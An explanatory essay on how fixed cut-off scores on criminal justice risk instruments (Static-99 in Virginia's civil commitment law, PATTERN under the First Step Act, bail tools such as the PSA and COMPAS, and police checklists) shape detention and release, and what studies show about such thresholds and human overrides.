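By 2015, 20 American states and the District of Columbia had laws allowing the civil commitment of sexual offenders. Most of these laws imply a threshold of absolute risk, for example by requiring that the man be "likely" to reoffend (Helmus, 2021, *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted*). Some laws and court rulings set a more exact threshold. Washington State's standard is "more likely than not", which means a probability above 50%. If correct decisions do no harm, that threshold implies that detaining a man who would not reoffend is exactly as bad as releasing one who would.

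Very few men have an estimated risk of reoffending above 50% when the estimate comes from an instrument alone. In routine samples, the expected five-year rates of sexual reoffending for Static-99R range from 1% at the bottom of the scale to 53% at the top. The published five-year estimates for Mr X, a hypothetical man with a long history of violent rapes, were all 39% or lower.

Recidivism rates after 20 to 25 years are roughly double the five-year rates, although the gap is smaller for men at higher risk. A man with a 30% risk over five years could therefore be well below the line for that period but close to it, or above it, over the rest of his life. Recent studies also often find lower rates than older ones. In a study of more than 17,000 men convicted of sexual offences in Texas, 4% were rearrested for a sexual offence within five years, compared with about 7% in a set of 12 representative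 samples.

Helmus finds it ironic that civil commitment, one of the most severe restrictions on liberty, depends on the least reliable information that risk scales provide. It usually requires a probability of reoffending, which varies much more from one sample to the next than a ranking does. A ranking is enough for most other decisions, such as who gets intensive treatment.

A legislature could avoid this problem by using a rank, for example by committing the riskiest 2% of men who leave prison each year. But that rule would detain the same share of men even if reoffending fell by half. The probability of reoffending is a better basis for detention, though it is harder to estimate.

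### A score written into Virginia's law

Virginia was the only state to write a specific risk instrument and cut-off score into its civil commitment statute, according to JLARC's *Review of the Civil Commitment of Sexually Violent Predators* (2012), a study by the state legislature's audit commission. From 2006, prison staff scored the Static-99 for every man nearing release after a listed sexual offence. Men who scored 5 or more, or 4 if the victim was under 13, went to a specialist evaluator, then to a review committee and possibly to court. The state had to release everyone else at the end of their sentences.

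Staff assessed 3,140 men between 2006 and mid-2011. The 2,397 below the line had no chance of commitment. Courts found about 40% of the other 743 to be "sexually violent predators", the legal term for men whom the state may commit or release under conditions. Among the men nearest the line, the 333 with a score of 4 and no victim under 13 had no chance of being found predators. The 285 with a score of 5 probably had a chance somewhat below 40%, because courts were more likely to reach that finding for men with higher scores.

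The difference in risk between these two groups was small, and estimates of it changed while the law stayed the same:

| Source of five-year rate | Score 4 | Score 5 | Score 7 | Score 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Static-99 | 26% | 32% | – | – |
| Updated Static-99 | 13% | 17% | 28% | 43% |
| Static-99R, routine samples | 9% | 11% | 19% | 30% |

When Virginia adopted the rule, a score of 5 corresponded to an estimated risk of about 32%. The instrument's developers later lowered the estimate to 17%, and one of them told JLARC that the original figures were "a fluke in the data". Officials kept using the old instrument because they believed the statute required it, although the statute also allowed a "comparable, scientifically validated instrument".

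After the newer versions came out, the state sent at least 275 men for further review under the old rule. JLARC estimated that 224 of them would have been below a comparable line on the newer versions. Thirty of the 224 were already in civil commitment, and another 25 were likely to follow. These estimates treat a score of 7 on either newer version as equivalent to the old 5. For Static-99R, 7 is too low to match the old rule, since it corresponds to a recidivism rate of only 19% in routine samples. A closer match, such as 9, would have put even more of the men below the line.

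Under the rule, the state also released some men whom officials thought dangerous. One man with a score of 3 told a prison counsellor he was afraid he could not control his compulsion to have sex with children. The Static-99 has no item for stated intentions, so the state could not review his case. One official estimated that there were three to five such men a year.

JLARC also argued that nobody can say whether a man who scores 5 is riskier than a man who scores 4. It relied on Hart, Michie and Cooke's mistaken individual intervals, which run from 4% to 92% for a score of 5. The updated rates in the table are a stronger argument against the rule, because the rates for 4 and 5 differ by only four percentage points.

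Abolishing the screening would have roughly quadrupled the number of full evaluations, so JLARC recommended keeping a threshold as a guideline that professionals could override. By 2015 the Code of Virginia (2015) also allowed the director of corrections to refer men with lower scores if their records showed sufficiently serious "aggravating circumstances". In 2018 the Virginia General Assembly's *Sexually violent predators; evidence-based assessment protocol* (2018) deleted the scores. Two agency heads now choose the screening protocol, and the Code of Virginia requires an annual report to legislators on the instrument and criteria. The protocol introduced in 2018 combines Static-99R with aggravating and mitigating factors.

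Changing the instrument can also change how many people reach the cut-off. Before 2006, Virginia used a shorter instrument, the RRASOR, with a threshold of 4, and about 7% of the men leaving prison after a listed offence reached it. With the Static-99, about a quarter did. One man had scored 1 on the RRASOR before his release in 2004. He returned to prison after a conviction for attempted breaking and entering, became eligible for review again, and argued that his earlier score should protect him. The Virginia judge W. Allan Sharrett ruled that the earlier score gave him no right to liberty.

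### Time credits in federal prisons

The First Step Act of 2018 lets eligible federal prisoners earn credits towards supervised release, home confinement or a residential centre. PATTERN, the risk instrument for federal prisoners, affects how fast they earn these credits and how easily they can use them. According to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the standard rate is 10 days of credit for every 30 days, rising to 15 for prisoners whose successive assessments put them at minimum or low risk. Prisoners at medium or high risk must also petition the warden before they can use their credits.

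The boundary between low and medium risk is therefore the important one. According to Prison Legal News' *Bureau of Justice Statistics Releases Latest First Step Act Data*, 15.2% of prisoners were at minimum risk in 2021, 31.2% at low, 19.3% at medium and 34.3% at high. More than half were thus at medium or high risk, the less favourable side of the boundary.

A PATTERN score can fall during a sentence, unlike a man's score under Virginia's rule. It may drop as a prisoner gets older or completes certain programmes, so someone a point above the boundary has a reason to take part. A late assessment can delay when a prisoner shows consecutive low results and starts earning at the higher rate. GAO found that about 75% of 57,902 new arrivals had their first risk assessment within the 28 days that prison policy allows.

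The cut points have changed for both technical and political reasons. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* corrected the points and score ranges for version 1.2, in which reviewers had found errors. The reviewers then built version 1.3, with separate scales for men and women and for general and violent reoffending.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) announced that the Department had adopted new cut points for the general scale at the Attorney General's direction. The Department wanted to reduce racial and ethnic disparities and give more prisoners the chance to earn credits towards release, while maintaining public safety. Score sheets from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) date the new cut points to 7 May 2022. A prisoner near a boundary could move to a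 lower risk level that day without any change in his conduct or his chance of reoffending.

This does not make the new cut points less valid than the old ones. Reoffending data cannot show how much disparity is acceptable or how many prisoners should benefit. The Department at least stated its aims, so critics can dispute them. But public reporting has declined. The duty to report annually to Congress expired in 2025, and GAO has asked Congress to consider extending it. As of January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* listed no review of PATTERN later than August 2024.

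PATTERN remains in use, and a higher risk level can help a prisoner get into a programme sooner, although it can also delay his release. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026) tells staff to take medium or high risk into account when they decide who gets a programme place first.

### Comparing people on either side of a line

Economists use regression discontinuity to measure the effect of a cut-off. They compare people just above it with people just below it, who should be alike in almost every other way. Suppose judges detain 20% of defendants who score 3 and 22% of those who score 4, but 34% of those who score 5, where the label changes from "low" to "medium". The trend alone would give 24% at a score of 5, so crossing the cut-off appears to add 10 percentage points.

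The method assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off, which is not always true. From June 2011, judges in Kentucky received a recommendation for lenient bail in cases with the highest "moderate" scores, but not in those with the lowest "high" scores. A gap between the two groups could come from the recommendation or from the labels. The labels were in use before June 2011, so researchers can separate the two effects by checking how much the gap changed after that date.

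Barenstein cites work by the economist Bo Cowgill indicating that judges sometimes use COMPAS scores to guide bail decisions, and that bail time affects what happens to defendants, including whether they reoffend. This complicates any test of accuracy, because if judges treat people above a cut-off differently, the reoffending rate above it partly reflects that treatment.

A jump in detention at a cut-off shows that the cut-off affects decisions, but not that the instrument is accurate. If a county secretly replaced its risk scores with random numbers and judges kept trusting them, detention would still jump at the cut-off. The size of the jump also does not show whether the cut-off is in the right place, or how a label affects people whose scores are far from it.

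Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, used a date instead of a score as the dividing line, comparing defendants in Texas booked just before and just after a risk score was introduced. Afterwards, judges released more people without requiring money and detained fewer before trial, and poor defendants seemed to account for most of the change. Violent reoffending before trial did not rise, though there were signs of a small increase in non-violent reoffending. These results concern the overall policy of using a score, so they provide little evidence about any one cut-off.

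A randomised trial can also test a whole policy, with fewer problems with comparison groups. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an instrument for bail hearings, uses nine risk factors. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) explains that the violence scale produces a warning flag only if the total is 4 or more points. In one version, for defendants whom no earlier rule covers, the PSA recommends release on a signature alone if the scores for missing court and for new crime are both below 5 on six-level scales.

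In the first randomised trial of such an instrument in court (1,891 cases), judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendations 70% of the time. Their rates of false positives and false negatives for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe this result in their review *Man and Machine* (March 2026) and conclude that risk instruments have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They also report a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies. The odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk instruments and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

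A cut-off can have a large effect on defendants near it but only a modest effect on average. If 5% of defendants are close enough to a cut-off to be affected by it, and crossing it raises their chance of detention by 10 percentage points, the detention rate for all defendants rises by only half a percentage point. The average is also a poor guide to the effect of rules like Virginia's old one, which left officials no discretion below the cut-off.

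### Fixed lines and human discretion

Without a fixed cut-off, each decision-maker applies a personal one, often inconsistently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk, mostly of missing court, nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next riskiest. In Virginia, the share of men considered sexually violent predators ranged from 28% to 75% depending on the evaluator. Some evaluators may have had more dangerous men to assess, but JLARC could not rule out bias, because nobody had systematically examined the reasons.

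With a published cut-off, people with the same score get the same treatment and have something definite to challenge. In a case that reached the Virginia Supreme Court and produced an opinion by Justice Barbara Milano Keenan, an inmate argued that his score was below the statutory minimum. A court can check how an evaluator scored each item much more easily than it can check a general impression of dangerousness.

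Evidence on overrides also favours rules. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that when bail judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation, 90% of them made less accurate decisions than the algorithm would have made, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Helmus opposes all professional overrides of risk scales because studies have repeatedly found that they make predictions worse. But these average results do not settle whether an override is justified in a case like that of the man in Virginia who said he expected to reoffend. A rule that allows rare exceptions for that sort of information might improve on both the score and ordinary discretion.

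A cut-off treats like cases alike only when they are scored on the same instrument. Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020), in *Forks Over Knives*, give the example of *State v. Gordon*, an Iowa case. Gordon was rated at high risk of sexual reoffending on SOTIPS, which has three categories, but average on Static-99R, which has five. Two agencies using different instruments could each follow their own rule correctly and still treat him differently. Greene and colleagues value consistency because it makes law predictable and guards against arbitrary decisions, but they warn that too much of it can lead a court to overlook a relevant difference between cases.

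The most recent criticism of fixed cut-offs concerns policing. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, report the views of a working group of academics and police that met in Oxford. They call thresholds "ultimately arbitrary" and think it unreasonable to treat someone who scores 29 differently from someone who scores 30. They add that the acceptable level of risk depends on the offence, since a 30% chance of violence is more serious than the same chance of a non-violent crime. They prefer probabilities over a stated period, which let an officer treat risks of 29% and 30% alike.

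The example of 29 and 30 is weaker than it looks, because the same reasoning would equate 28 with 29, 27 with 28, and so on, until officers had to treat everyone alike. An officer who has to choose between two actions will draw a line somewhere, and if no policy states it, nobody can review it. Kent and colleagues recognise this danger when they warn that untrained staff may simply treat any probability above 0.7 as "high risk". The objection to a cut-off is much stronger when the response can vary by degree. Police in England and Wales, for example, decide how often to visit registered sexual offenders at home, and could increase the number of visits gradually with risk.

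DASH, a checklist that British police use in domestic abuse cases, began as a way to structure conversations with victims about known risks, but its gradings now determine who gets coordinated help from several agencies. Victims graded "standard" or "medium" typically receive little or no specialist follow-up. One study found that officers' predictions based on DASH were not much better than chance, so a victim just below "high" may miss out on coordinated help because of a distinction that the checklist cannot reliably make.

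Kent and colleagues want police leaders to help set cut-offs and developers to report accuracy at every possible cut-off, for example with an ROC curve. They would let officers override a tool only for circumstances it does not capture, and would require written reasons. Oversight committees would monitor how often officers overrode the tool and in which direction. Under this rule, an officer could cite a threat from a gang, but not a long criminal record that the tool had already counted.
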